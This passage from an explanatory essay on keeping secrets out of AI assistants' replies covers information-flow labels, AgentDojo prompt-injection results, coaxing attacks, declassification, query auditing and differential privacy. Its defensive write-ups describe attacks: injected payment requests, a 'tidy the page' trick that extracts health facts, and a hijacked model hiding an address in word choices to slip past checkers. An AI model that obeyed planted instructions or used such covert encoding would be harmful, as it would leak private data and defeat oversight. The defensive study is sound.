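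CaMeL tracks some of these indirect leaks, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. In a freight version of their example, a program starts with two public values, A and B, both true. It sets A to false if the truck is carrying phones. It then sets B to false if A is still true. Finally, it e-mails an outsider if B is still true. When the truck is carrying phones, A becomes false, so the program skips the step that would have changed B. B keeps its public label, and the e-mail goes out. With any other load, no e-mail goes out, so the outsider learns whether the truck is carrying phones. The leak occurs because CaMeL updates a value's label only when the program changes the value.

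The other gap is that the code for rerunning a failed program doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks take place in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacks appear where untrusted text naturally would, such as the body of an e-mail. Ordinary code checks whether an e-mail went out or money moved, so the scoring doesn't rely on a model.

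Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES. With policies on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers discounted cases the benchmark had misjudged. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and Randori, an assistant written in their own programming language, three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed without attacks, with the first two rows averaged over the four settings.

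| System | Model | Settings | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on | Successful attacks, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | GPT-4o | All four | 84% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | All four | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | Banking | Always on | 75% | 2 of 432 |

The policies stopped nearly every attack, but the assistants completed far fewer tasks. Handles recovered part of that loss, since FIDES completed more tasks under its policies than the ordinary assistant did. The gap between them was 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. The models in these tests are old, and newer ones would probably handle the extra steps better. The banking results come from so few tasks that the 95% margins of error are around 20 points or more. Randori's lead over CaMeL without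 policies is therefore not meaningful, though its lead over CaMeL with policies is more substantial.

A better model can't recover every lost task, because the policies forbid some of them. Several banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which a policy against acting on untrusted text should prevent. Randori completes some of these because its planning model can declare, before it reads anything, that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data. Both successful attacks exploited this. The user had asked the assistant to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request, which labels can't distinguish from the real bill because it is in the same place.

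These results are good evidence about a thief who writes in the freight company's delivery-notes field, but much weaker evidence about a customer who tries to coax out an address, because AgentDojo's users are honest. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, and their tests used handles to hide only untrusted data, not confidential data. They also left replies to the user unchecked, although at the freight company a reply is the most likely place for a leak. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks each item before it appears on the user's screen, as it does before a tool call.

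AgentDojo's tasks are also short. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's plans for them average about five tool calls, compared with 41 in a version that operates a computer's desktop. The freight company would also have to write the policies, which means choosing among many possibilities. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports experiments on CaMeL without policies, partly because those choices would have been arbitrary.

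### Evidence about coaxing

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker whom AgentDojo leaves out, an outsider who talks to an assistant that has someone else's records. They began with the strict identity-checking procedure that had performed best in the last round of Zhang and Yang's simulations. Against it, the attacks from those simulations obtained only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items, while three new attacks obtained between 43.8% and 75.6%.

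In one of them, the attacker asks the assistant to tidy a shared page that mixes true and false statements about a man's health. The assistant deletes the false statements, which reveals that the remaining ones are true, even though it writes nothing about him itself. Under its procedure, the assistant is supposed to check identities whenever someone requests information, but it doesn't recognise the tidying task as such a request.

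Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, uses software to intercept every attempt to write or share something, so it doesn't depend on the assistant recognising anything. If the recipient is unknown and protected records could be involved, a second model compares the outgoing content with those records. The second model never sees the conversation, so the attacker's story can't reach it. Leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3% of items across the tests, and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative.

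The second model is still a filter and can make mistakes, though unlike most filters it is given the records. Shim and colleagues also did not test prompt injection, so a company that faces both kinds of attacker can't rely on this result alone.

### What the quarantined model can still do

In the glasses example, the quarantined model has to read the driver's file to find his address. If a hijacker had added a false notice to the file that the driver had moved again, the quarantined model might return the hijacker's address, and the planning model would send the glasses there without detecting the error.

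The danger is greater when the same call contains both a secret and an attacker's text. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a quarantined model that drafts a reply to an e-mail using other messages in the inbox. Instructions hidden in the e-mail could make the model encode confidential information in the draft. The planning model receives only a handle to the draft and would send it unchanged.

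Labels can prevent this. In *SPA*, the quarantined model's output keeps the labels of everything that went into it, so a draft based on confidential messages can't go to an outsider. Another precaution is to give the quarantined model one party's text at a time and restrict its answers. To collect a month's invoices, for instance, the assistant can make a separate call for each file and accept only a yes or no on whether the file is an invoice. Someone who writes a hostile file can still get it onto the list, but could have done the same with a fake invoice. Enough short answers can still reveal a secret, as when repeated yes-or-no checks narrow down a hidden price.

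Strict labels cause a problem known as label creep. Labels only get stricter as data combines, so an assistant that has read one secret may have to treat everything it does afterwards as secret. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in groups of cooperating agents, without using any language models. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced that share, as did letting agents pass data directly instead of through intermediaries, but no arrangement eliminated the problem.

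A different remedy is to work out which data influenced a tool call and drop the labels from the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo. The best existing method removed 38.3% of the unnecessary labels. The new method removed more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new method let no attack past an integrity policy.

### A form with a missing field

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when an assistant with wider access than it needs gets stuck. In one scenario, a user wants to return a purchase and gives the assistant only the details that the return should need. The website requires one more item, which the assistant can find only by searching the user's account, which also contains payment details and other people's contact information. After finding the item, the assistant reaches a series of optional fields, with friendly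 notes suggesting that more information will speed things up. The page contains no injection or hidden content.

The researchers tried this with three browser assistants and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using invented data. The scenarios also covered job applications, travel bookings and medical forms. In runs that completed the task, the assistants disclosed an average of 38.6% of the other people's details that the researchers were tracking. The researchers also scored the range and sensitivity of excess information about the user, and the combined score averaged 36.2 out of 100.

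The models did not always search for the missing information. In the job application, several invented a plausible e-mail address instead, which protected the user's data but ruined the application. In the travel booking, several disclosed more when the user had supplied everything. With nothing left to look for, they paid more attention to the website's suggestions.

Telling the assistants to stay within bounds had limited success. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the sources they could open and the fields they could submit, 23.3% of runs completed the task without an improper disclosure, up from 10.3%. But the share that completed the task at all fell to 29.8%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another.

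A check just before submission worked much better. A second model compared each field with what the user had supplied and cleared any optional field that contained more than that. The score for excess information about the user fell from 32.4 to 1.2, and disclosure of other people's details fell from 43.9% to 1.4%, with no change in the number of completed tasks. But the check couldn't clear required fields, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details in them. The check also happened after the assistant had read the secrets, and so would a person's approval at that stage.

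All these defences limited what the assistant held at the start but still let it reach the extra sources. A login that gave access to only the one order would have kept the payment details and contacts out of the assistant's context, whatever the form required.

Handles alone would not have been enough. Suppose a customer's warehouse requires an online form before a truck may enter, and the form asks for the driver's home address. The freight assistant cannot read the address, but it has a handle called HOME_ADDRESS and may well put it in the box of the same name. The address is protected by a rule that home addresses may go only to the courier firm. Because of that rule, the software will not replace the handle with the real address. The box stays empty, and somebody at the freight company has to ring the warehouse and ask why it needs the address.

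## Declassification: who decides what may be released, and what a refusal reveals

Declassification is a deliberate decision, under a stated policy, to release some information derived from a secret. The rule that home addresses may go only to the courier firm is a small example. Someone at the freight company decided that couriers need addresses and warehouses don't. Most useful replies depend on such a decision. When a customer asks when a load will arrive, the company works out the answer from the truck's position. A different position can produce a different reply, so the assistant no longer satisfies noninterference.

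Sun, Tang and Chen (2011) note in *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis* that strict noninterference would also hinder password checks and online shopping. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that even a failed login releases information, because the guesser learns that the guess was wrong.

Declassification differs from access control, which determines who may read a record. A sales manager may be allowed to open the table of contract rates when a customer is not, but declassification determines what the customer can still learn from the table, such as the average rate on a route. Redaction, which removes words or fields from a document, is one way to carry out a declassification decision, but a clerk can redact without making one. If the clerk deletes a driver's name but leaves a sentence about the only woman who drives out of the Omaha depot,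 people who know the depot can still identify her.

A small change to the noninterference equation defines exactly what a policy permits. Let d(s) be the part of the secret s that the policy releases. The replies r to a customer's messages m must satisfy P(r | s, m) = P(r | s′, m) whenever d(s) = d(s′). If the policy releases only the average rate, two freight companies with the same average but different individual rates must have the same probability of giving each reply to the same messages.

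*Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011) gives the example of a program that prints 1 if a secret number is zero and 2 if it isn't. The program is safe under a policy that releases whether the number is zero, but unsafe under one that releases only whether the number is negative, because the program prints different outputs for the secret numbers 0 and 1, neither of which is negative.

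### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify policies by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

For the freight assistant, the "what" might be a load's arrival date and nothing else about the truck's position. Limiting the amount of information is not enough. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that allows a system to reveal up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and learn all sixteen after four purchases.

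The freight company would make the same mistake if it let the assistant confirm whether a truck was within 50 miles of any place a customer named. Each reply would be only a yes or no, but a thief could name one town after another until the replies narrowed the truck's position to a short stretch of road. If the assistant answered only about the customer's own warehouse, the customer would just learn when to get the loading dock ready.

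Some systems record an owner for each piece of data and let only that owner authorize its release. The freight company could treat drivers as the owners of their addresses, so a dispatcher would need a driver's agreement before giving out that driver's address.

The "where" matters because a company can check one component more carefully than a whole system. For example, the company could let information about truck positions reach customers only through the program that turns those positions into estimated arrival dates. An auditor would then need to read only that program to find out what customers could learn about a truck's position.

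The "when" usually means after some event, such as a payment. For example, the assistant might give out a collection code only after the driver has checked in at the gate. Sabelfeld and Sands also include under "when" secrets that an attacker could extract only with an impractical amount of computing. They leave out why a system releases something, since people should settle that before they write the code.

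Policies change, so someone also has to control the changes. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015) distinguishes the information flows a policy can permit, the way it switches between them as the system runs, and a meta-policy that limits which switches can ever happen. For example, a dispatcher might let a customer follow one delayed load until it arrives. The meta-policy could forbid anyone from granting similar access to home addresses, so a thief who fooled a dispatcher still wouldn't get one.

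Temporary permissions can also combine to let information pass from A to B under one permission and from B to C under a later one, although no policy ever let A's information go to C. Broberg and colleagues argue that whether this is a leak depends on the case. At the freight company it probably would be. If the assistant saved the delayed truck's position in the customer's notes, and the customer's subcontractors later got access to them, the position would reach people nobody had approved.

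### Four tests for a definition of safe release

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose four principles for checking any definition of a safe release. One of them, conservativity, requires the definition to match noninterference when the policy releases nothing. The freight company releases nothing about home addresses to customers, so changing an address must not change anything a customer can observe.

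Semantic consistency requires that replacing a part of a program that doesn't release anything itself with code that behaves identically should not change whether the program counts as safe. If two ways of looking up a load always return the same record, a definition of safety shouldn't accept one and reject the other. An automatic checker can't fully meet this standard, because no program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code behave identically. The company should therefore expect a cautious checker to reject some harmless code.

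Monotonicity of release requires that permitting more releases never make a safe system unsafe. A policy that counts releases can violate this principle. Suppose the assistant may reveal either the depot a load leaves from or its departure time, but not both. It reveals the depot, then repeats a departure time from the public timetable. The customer has learned nothing new from the timetable, but if a programmer has marked that time as a release, it counts as a second release and violates the policy. Removing the mark removes the violation. Sabelfeld and Sands treat a policy's failure to satisfy a principle as a warning that needs an explanation, not as proof that the policy is bad.

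Non-occlusion requires that an approved release not hide an unapproved one. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive definition that compares what an outsider sees in two runs of a program and excuses any difference if either run included an approved release. This definition satisfies the other three principles, but it would allow an assistant that gave a customer the approved average rate to attach the entire rate table. An auditor might make the same mistake by finding the approval for the average without checking what else was released.

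Non-occlusion is also hard to prove. Sun and colleagues proved that their definition satisfies the other three principles, but they explain that proving non-occlusion would need a separate account of which flows are secure, and that account is what they were trying to check.

### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

The thief who names one town after another is steering a release that the company approved. Robust declassification rules this out by requiring that an active attacker, who can influence the system, learn no more about its secrets than a passive one, who only watches. If an attacker can't tell two secrets apart by watching, nothing they write may help them do so. Formally, let a be any text the attacker might supply, and let 0 mean that the attacker supplies nothing. If P(r | s, 0) = P(r | s′, 0) for every r, then P(r | s, a) = P(r | s′, a) must hold for every r and every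 a.

Suppose a dispatcher asks the company's internal assistant to e-mail a customer the position of a delayed load. The customer couldn't have looked up the position, but the dispatcher meant to release it. If the assistant instead sends the same e-mail because it followed an instruction that an outsider wrote in the delivery notes, the release isn't robust, because the outsider made the decision.

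FIDES can distinguish these cases if the operator turns on its policy against acting on untrusted data but leaves off its check on recipients. The dispatcher's request is trusted, so the software allows the e-mail to someone who is not an approved reader, on the assumption that the dispatcher intended this. If the planning model has read the delivery notes, its context is no longer trusted and the software blocks the e-mail. Hiding the notes behind a handle keeps the context trusted, so the dispatcher's request can still go through.

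This protects the decision from outsiders but doesn't make it a good one. Sabelfeld and Sands observe that under robust declassification, any leak counts as intended unless an attacker can affect it. If the company's software posted every driver's address on its website each morning, the release would be robust as long as no outsider could influence it.

In the customer chat, by contrast, strict robustness would forbid nearly everything, because customers choose what the assistant releases when they ask about a shipment, and any customer could be an attacker. A weaker property, qualified robustness, allows these requests through endorsement, a step after which the system treats an untrusted value as trusted. The freight company's software can compare the shipment number with the customer's login and endorse the number only if the shipment belongs to that customer. Customers can then choose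 only among releases the company has already approved for them.

The short fixed answers that FIDES can accept from a quarantined model also limit how much information a release reveals. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight depots at most three. But even one bit can be valuable, for example to a hijacker who wants to know whether a truck is carrying phones.

### Government practice

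In the United States, permission to read a secret does not include permission to release it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, gives the power to declassify information to the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, and anyone authorized in writing. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document, and the agency must declassify whatever no longer meets the standard for classification.

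Intelligence agencies also prepare a shareable version of a report when they first write it. Intelligence Community Directive 209, issued in 2012, covers tearlines, the portions of a report that give its substance without identifying sensitive sources or methods. Whoever writes a tearline has seen the full report, but a recipient such as a police officer can't question the writer. An assistant given only tearlines could answer some questions and would have no sources to reveal.

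### A person, fixed code or a second model

The freight company needs someone or something to write its own tearlines, and a person is the obvious choice for unusual cases. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that limits a person's approval to a single release, with a particular agent, recipient, message and set of source document versions. If the message changes afterwards, the approval no longer applies. The source data keeps its labels, so the next release needs a new approval. An agent can't avoid this by passing the data to a helper agent, because the labels stay with the data.

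But approving 500 requests a day at half a minute each would take an employee more than four hours. Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of confirmation prompts and that attackers can trick them too. An employee's time is better spent reviewing material that the assistant can reuse, such as a page about the company's claims procedure. Someone checks the page once, and customers can't change its contents through their requests.

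Fixed code treats everyone the same, however persuasive they are. *VERONICA* (Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld, 2020) discusses a program that releases a secret message only if it passes a signature check, and a policy that releases only the average of the last five inputs. The paper presents a method for proving that a program releases information only when its policy permits, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Fixed code works well on numbers and form fields but badly on ordinary prose. If the company's code deleted the address field from the file of the driver who lost his glasses, it would leave the note about him moving in with his sister.

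A second model could read the whole file, find that note and write a version without the address, and the customer-facing assistant would see only that version. But the second model would then have the address and, like a quarantined model, might follow instructions that a hijacker has hidden in the file. It could encode the address in its version in a way that no reviewer would notice. For example, choosing between two equally natural words in 20 places encodes 20 bits, enough to single out one address among a million.

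A third model added to check the summary would have the same problem. The checker must be given the address to look for it, and it must read the summary, which may contain instructions meant for the checker, so it would need a checker of its own.

This regress stops at a model that no outsider can influence. If everything the second model reads comes from people who may know the driver's address, the address is not a secret for that model. The company could get close to this by having the model summarize staff-written documents in advance, without seeing any customer's question. FlowSeal's second model partly does this, since it never sees the conversation, but it still reads the outgoing text, which an attacker may have shaped.

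Unfortunately, much of what the company would want to summarise comes from outsiders, including complaints, delivery notes and customers' own documents. For this material, combining a model with fixed code probably makes sense. The model would fill in a short form for each complaint, with the date and one of a few set causes, such as late delivery or damage. The code would reject anything that didn't fit the form and release only the approved fields. A hostile complaint could still make the model pick the wrong cause, but it would have very little room to hide an address in the released fields.

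### When the choice gives the secret away

A system can release only approved facts and still reveal a secret by its choice of which fact to release. In an example from Schoepe and colleagues, a program may release a person's day and month of birth but not the year. It releases the day if the person was born after 2000 and the month otherwise. Anyone who knows how the program works can tell from this choice whether the person was born after 2000. Printing the number without saying whether it is a day or a month would hide the choice only some of the time, since a number above 12 must be a day.

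The security definition in *VERONICA* accepts this program if the policy only checks that each released value is a day or a month of birth. The definition ensures that an observer learns new information only from approved releases, but it doesn't directly limit what those releases reveal, so it fails the non-occlusion principle. Schoepe and colleagues show that the definition can impose this limit on programs whose next step never depends on a secret that may not be released.

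The freight company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its assistant gives the live position of any truck to anyone who has the truck's number, unless the load is valuable. A thief walks through a truck stop, notes the numbers painted on 50 cabs and asks about each one. The assistant gives him 47 positions and refuses to give the other three. From the refusals he learns which three trucks carry valuable loads, and he doesn't need their positions because he is already at the truck stop with them. To prevent this, the company could refuse to give live positions for all trucks, or decide based on who is asking instead of what is in the truck.

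A company may sometimes decide to accept what a refusal reveals. Balliu and colleagues describe a program that sells data at a secret cost, which it may reveal only if the cost is no higher than a set maximum. When the program withholds the cost, the buyer learns that it is above the maximum. Their policy therefore lists "whether the cost is above the maximum" as a separate release. Listing it makes it harder for whoever approves the policy to overlook.

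### Refusals that the questioner could have predicted

Refusals can also leak information when questions overlap. Database researchers use the term "auditor" for the software that decides whether to answer a question. In Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*, a user asks for a figure such as the sum or maximum of a chosen group of records, and the auditor checks whether the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal something secret.

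Suppose the freight company charges customers A, B and C a flat rate per load on one route. It will give out the highest rate in a group, but not any single customer's rate. A competitor asks for the highest rate among A, B and C, and the answer is $1,200. The competitor then asks for the highest rate among A and B. If that is also $1,200, the auditor can answer, because the competitor won't know whether A or B pays it. If it is $1,100, the auditor refuses, because the answer would show that C pays $1,200.

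The refusal doesn't protect C. A competitor who knows that the auditor refuses only when the higher of A and B is below $1,200 can infer from the refusal that C pays $1,200, so the auditor has withheld only the $1,100.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Their auditor decides whether to answer question qₜ using only the questions q₁ to qₜ and the earlier answers a₁ to aₜ₋₁, without looking at the true answer to qₜ. It considers every possible answer to qₜ that fits the earlier ones, and refuses if any of them would reveal a customer's rate. In the example, the highest of A and B could be $1,100, which would expose C, so the auditor refuses whatever the true figure is. The competitor could have run the same calculation and predicted the refusal, so it learns nothing from being refused. The auditor is called simulatable because the person asking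 can simulate its decisions.

This auditor refuses many harmless questions. If no two customers pay the same rate and each is equally likely to pay the most, the true answer would have been safe two times out of three. The protection depends on what counts as revealing a rate. In the simplest version, only an exact figure counts, so the auditor might allow answers that narrow a rate to within a few dollars. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim consider a stricter version, in which answers must not greatly change the probability that a value lies in any small range. A later paper, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, proposes an auditor whose refusals are safe even when users mix several kinds of question, including sums, maximums and minimums.

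An auditor also has to know about every earlier answer. Customers can share the answers they get, so the company would need one history for all of them, and one customer's question could lead to a refusal for another a year later. The assistant must answer such questions only through the auditor. If it mentioned in passing that A gets a good deal on that route, the history would be missing that answer.

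Outside databases, too, a refusal reveals nothing if the questioner could have predicted it from what they already knew. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has certain records when their existence is itself classified. This reply protects the secret only if the agency also gives it when it has no such records.

### Telling the truth about what the assistant doesn't know

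An auditor could also hide a refusal by lying, for example by claiming that the highest rate among A and B was $1,200. Database researchers have studied systems that mix lies with refusals. Lying would be a bad policy for an assistant that talks to customers, because a customer who caught it in one lie about rates would have little reason to believe its delivery dates.

When an assistant holds a secret, a direct question forces it to reveal the secret, lie or decline to answer. If it declines honestly, it admits that there is something to tell, and a determined caller will argue for an exception. If it doesn't have the secret and can't look it up, it can truthfully say so, for example by replying that it doesn't have drivers' addresses. It can tell everyone the same thing, so the reply reveals nothing about any driver, and no argument will produce an address.

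The reply has to be true. If the assistant could look up the address with a tool, telling the caller "I don't have it" would be misleading, even if the address isn't in its context. An assistant with a handle should explain that it can have a parcel sent to the driver's home but can't see where that is. It also shouldn't imply that nobody at the company knows. The designers can't solve the problem by giving the assistant a false story, such as that the company never carries phones. The assistant would repeat the story in good faith, but the company would still be lying to its customers.

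An assistant that doesn't have the secret may still answer dishonestly, because language models sometimes make up what they don't know, as several did in the GapLeak job application. A freight assistant that made up a driver's home address wouldn't reveal the real one, but it might send an angry customer to a stranger's home.

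## Summaries and aggregates in place of records

A customer asks the freight company's assistant whether $1,140 is a normal price for a load from Omaha to Denver. The assistant can answer using a figure the company has calculated from its contracts, or a version of the records with the sensitive parts removed, without access to the contracts themselves.

Suppose one record reads: "On 3 March, Hartley Pharmacy paid $1,140 to send insulin from Omaha to Denver. Ana Ruiz delivered it late because her daughter was ill." The company could reduce it in several ways.

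| Method | What the assistant gets | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | "On 3 March, [removed] paid [removed] to send insulin from Omaha to Denver. [Removed] delivered it late because her daughter was ill." | Everything nobody thought to delete |
| Replacing names | The same record, with "Customer 17" and "Driver 4" | All other details, and the link between Customer 17's loads |
| Making values coarser | "In March, a pharmacy paid $1,000 to $1,200 to send medicine from Nebraska to Colorado." | Vaguer facts that may still fit only one customer |
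| Summarising | "A medical load arrived late for family reasons." | Whatever the writer thought important |
| Aggregating | "In March, 31 loads went from Omaha to Denver at an average of $1,090. Three were late." | Totals that people can compare with other totals |
| Generating synthetic records | An invented load of printers, priced like the real ones | The patterns in the real data, and sometimes a near copy of an unusual record |

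Replacing customers' names with labels can still leave them identifiable. A competitor that saw Hartley's insulin leave Omaha on 3 March can match that load to Customer 17 and learn that every other load under that label is Hartley's too. Synthetic records are useful for testing software or fine-tuning a model, but an assistant can't use them to tell a customer where a real load is.

### How much detail a model can do without

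People often give a model more than it needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured this excess in 315 real chat messages full of personal details and 218 medical and legal exam questions. Their software could keep each detail, make it coarser (a city in the U.S. instead of New York) or replace it with a bare label. It started with the least detailed version and restored detail gradually until the model's answer was as good as its answer to the original.

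In the chat messages, 85.7% of the details could be deleted for GPT-5, and only 5.7% had to stay exactly as the user had written them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 69.7% had to stay as written. Even more could be deleted from the exam questions, but the researchers had kept only questions that all nine of their models already answered correctly five times in a row. Deleting details protected them better than making them less specific. When other models tried to guess the originals from the remaining text, they recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of the deleted details and 5.6% to 14.9% of the less specific ones.

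The search needs the model's answer to the full message to evaluate the shorter ones, so it can identify unnecessary details only after the model has answered the full message. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to decide in advance which details they needed, the models tended to make details less specific when they could have deleted them.

In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make this decision in advance for assistants that operate apps. These assistants often send the whole screen, which might include a notification with a login code, to a remote model. Minim runs on the user's device and gives each item on the screen two scores from 0 to 10, one for sensitivity and one for how much the task needs it. It removes items that score below 1 for need. If a remaining item scores 5 or more for sensitivity, Minim replaces the sensitive value with a placeholder.

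In 662 test cases, Minim kept 94.9% of the items that the task needed and exposed 10.1% as much unneeded sensitive content as the full screen would have. Raising the threshold for need reduced the exposure further, but above about 3, the share of needed items that survived fell quickly. When the researchers deleted the sensitive items instead of replacing them with placeholders, only 90.5% of the needed items survived. The researchers counted surviving items but didn't check whether an assistant could finish the tasks with them. They also left out prompt injection and anything a remote model might piece together from many screens.

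Assistants also pass details on to their tools. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. A weather service needs only the city, but the models often sent the full address and sometimes the reason for the appointment. Of their tool calls, 81% to 88% included private details that the tool didn't need, and explicit privacy instructions reduced this only to 36% to 76%.

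Li and Xu's software rewrites each call before it goes out. It can delete a field, shorten an address to a city, substitute a dummy value or round off coordinates. Over 307 calls, it lowered a score for unnecessary exposure by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model. The score covers only the details the software detects, and its default detector missed more than half of the direct identifiers, such as phone numbers. Every rewritten call was still valid in form, but when the researchers ran 20 tasks to the end, only 16 gave equivalent results. The four failures were all map requests in which the software had deleted a necessary address.

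Replacing a sensitive detail with an invented one is sometimes better than deleting it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 requests with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time and used a scoring model to compare the answers. When the user wanted a task carried out, deleting facts about people and relationships lowered the score by an average of 14.25 points, whereas deleting health information raised it by 0.19. Replacing the health information with an invented detail scored 14.04 points lower than deleting it, because the model then worked from a false fact. In personal conversations, the invented detail scored 1.64 points higher than deletion, since the model could still respond with sympathy.

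The same study found that some details duplicate each other, so deleting only one protects little. If the freight company deletes the word "insulin" but leaves an instruction to keep the load between 2 and 8 degrees, a thief can still guess that the load is medicine. The researchers trained a small model, Veilmind-4B, to account for such patterns. With its more permissive setting, 86.8% of answers were at least as good as the originals, but 40.5% of the sensitive statements got through even with the stricter setting.

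All four studies suggest that assistants could work with records containing much less information than usual, and stronger models seem to need less than weaker ones. But a 40% leak rate is far too high for drivers' addresses, and none of the studies tested a customer who tries to coax the assistant into revealing what is left in the records.

### Subtracting one average from another

Aggregates leave out individual records, but comparing two aggregates can reveal one. Suppose five customers on a route pay an average of $1,040 a load. One of them leaves, and the average for the other four, whose rates haven't changed, is $1,000. The five rates added up to 5 × $1,040 = $5,200, and the remaining four add up to 4 × $1,000 = $4,000, so the customer who left paid $1,200. A competitor who asked for the average in both months and knew who had left could work out that customer's exact rate, although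 the assistant never held it.

This can happen even with large groups. With 500 customers and averages rounded to the nearest cent, the same subtraction gives the departed customer's rate to within $5.

Percentages can leak information in the same way. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives an example in which a tool sorts 100 conversations by the user's level of frustration. The tool reports 70% as low and 29% as medium, and hides the remaining category because too few users are in it. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation was rated high. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

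Rounding the freight averages to the nearest dollar would stop this subtraction from revealing the rate, which could then be almost anywhere in a range about $1,000 wide. But an attacker who can ask many questions can overcome small errors.

### Rebuilding records from inexact answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in a 2003 paper, *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*. Their argument can be applied to a freight company with 100 customers, each of whom either ships medicines or doesn't. A thief can name any group of customers and ask how many of them ship medicines, and the company alters each answer by up to 3.

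The thief asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of 100 yeses and noes that fits every answer to within 3. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. He may find a different list, but it can be wrong about at most 12 customers.

Some customers may ship medicines but be marked "no" on his list. The true count for this group is its full size, and the count according to his list is zero. Both are within 3 of the company's answer, so they differ by at most 6, and the group has at most six members. By the same reasoning, he has wrongly marked at most six customers "yes", so he is right about at least 88 of the 100.

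Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also gave a fast attack that uses a manageable number of random groups. It recovers nearly all the records if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people (10 in this example). In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2020), Aloni Cohen and Nissim reported a successful attack of this kind on a commercial system for answering statistical questions.

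### Differential privacy

The company therefore needs to know how much error is enough. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, provides a way to calculate this by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a system releases.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two sets of records that differ in one record, let M be the partly random procedure that produces the answer, and let E be any set of possible answers. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such x, x′ and E,

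P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, and the simplest methods set it to zero. If both were zero, the system would satisfy noninterference, and its answers would reveal nothing about the records.

The best-known way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to the true answer. The company first works out Δ, the most that one customer's record could change the answer. It then draws the noise z from a distribution with density (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b = Δ/ε. Small amounts of noise are the most likely, and the average size is b. One customer's record can therefore change the probability density of any output by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε.

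Suppose rates lie between $800 and $1,400. One customer can move the average of five rates by at most $600/5 = $120, so at ε = 1 the average error is $120. With 500 customers, the average error is $600/500 = $1.20. The company has to fix the range in advance and count any higher rate as $1,400, because one extreme contract could otherwise move the average further.

The noise defeats the subtraction attack on five customers. To find the departed customer's rate, the competitor multiplies the first average by five and the second by four, then subtracts. The multiplication also multiplies the noise, so the result is off by $900 on average, which is more than the $600 range of possible rates.

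At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so a competitor who thinks a customer is equally likely to pay $1,000 or $1,200 can become at most 73% sure of either after seeing one answer. This holds even if the competitor already knows every other customer's rate. Differential privacy doesn't hide the general level of prices on the route, which is what the assistant is supposed to tell people.

### Why long conversations use up the protection

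Privacy loss adds up with each answer. If the company gives k answers about the same customers, each with a privacy loss of ε, the total loss is at most kε. After 20 answers at ε = 1, that bound is 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the guarantee no longer means much. For example, a customer who asks for the same average 100 times and gets fresh noise each time can average the answers and reduce the typical error to about a tenth.

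The company can prevent this by saving its first answer and repeating it, which reveals nothing more. But customers rarely repeat a question exactly. They might ask about Omaha to Denver, then about refrigerated trucks only, then about the months since January, and each version is a new question about overlapping records. The assistant may also run a dozen queries to answer one request. The total privacy loss, like the auditor's history of answers, has to cover all customers together.

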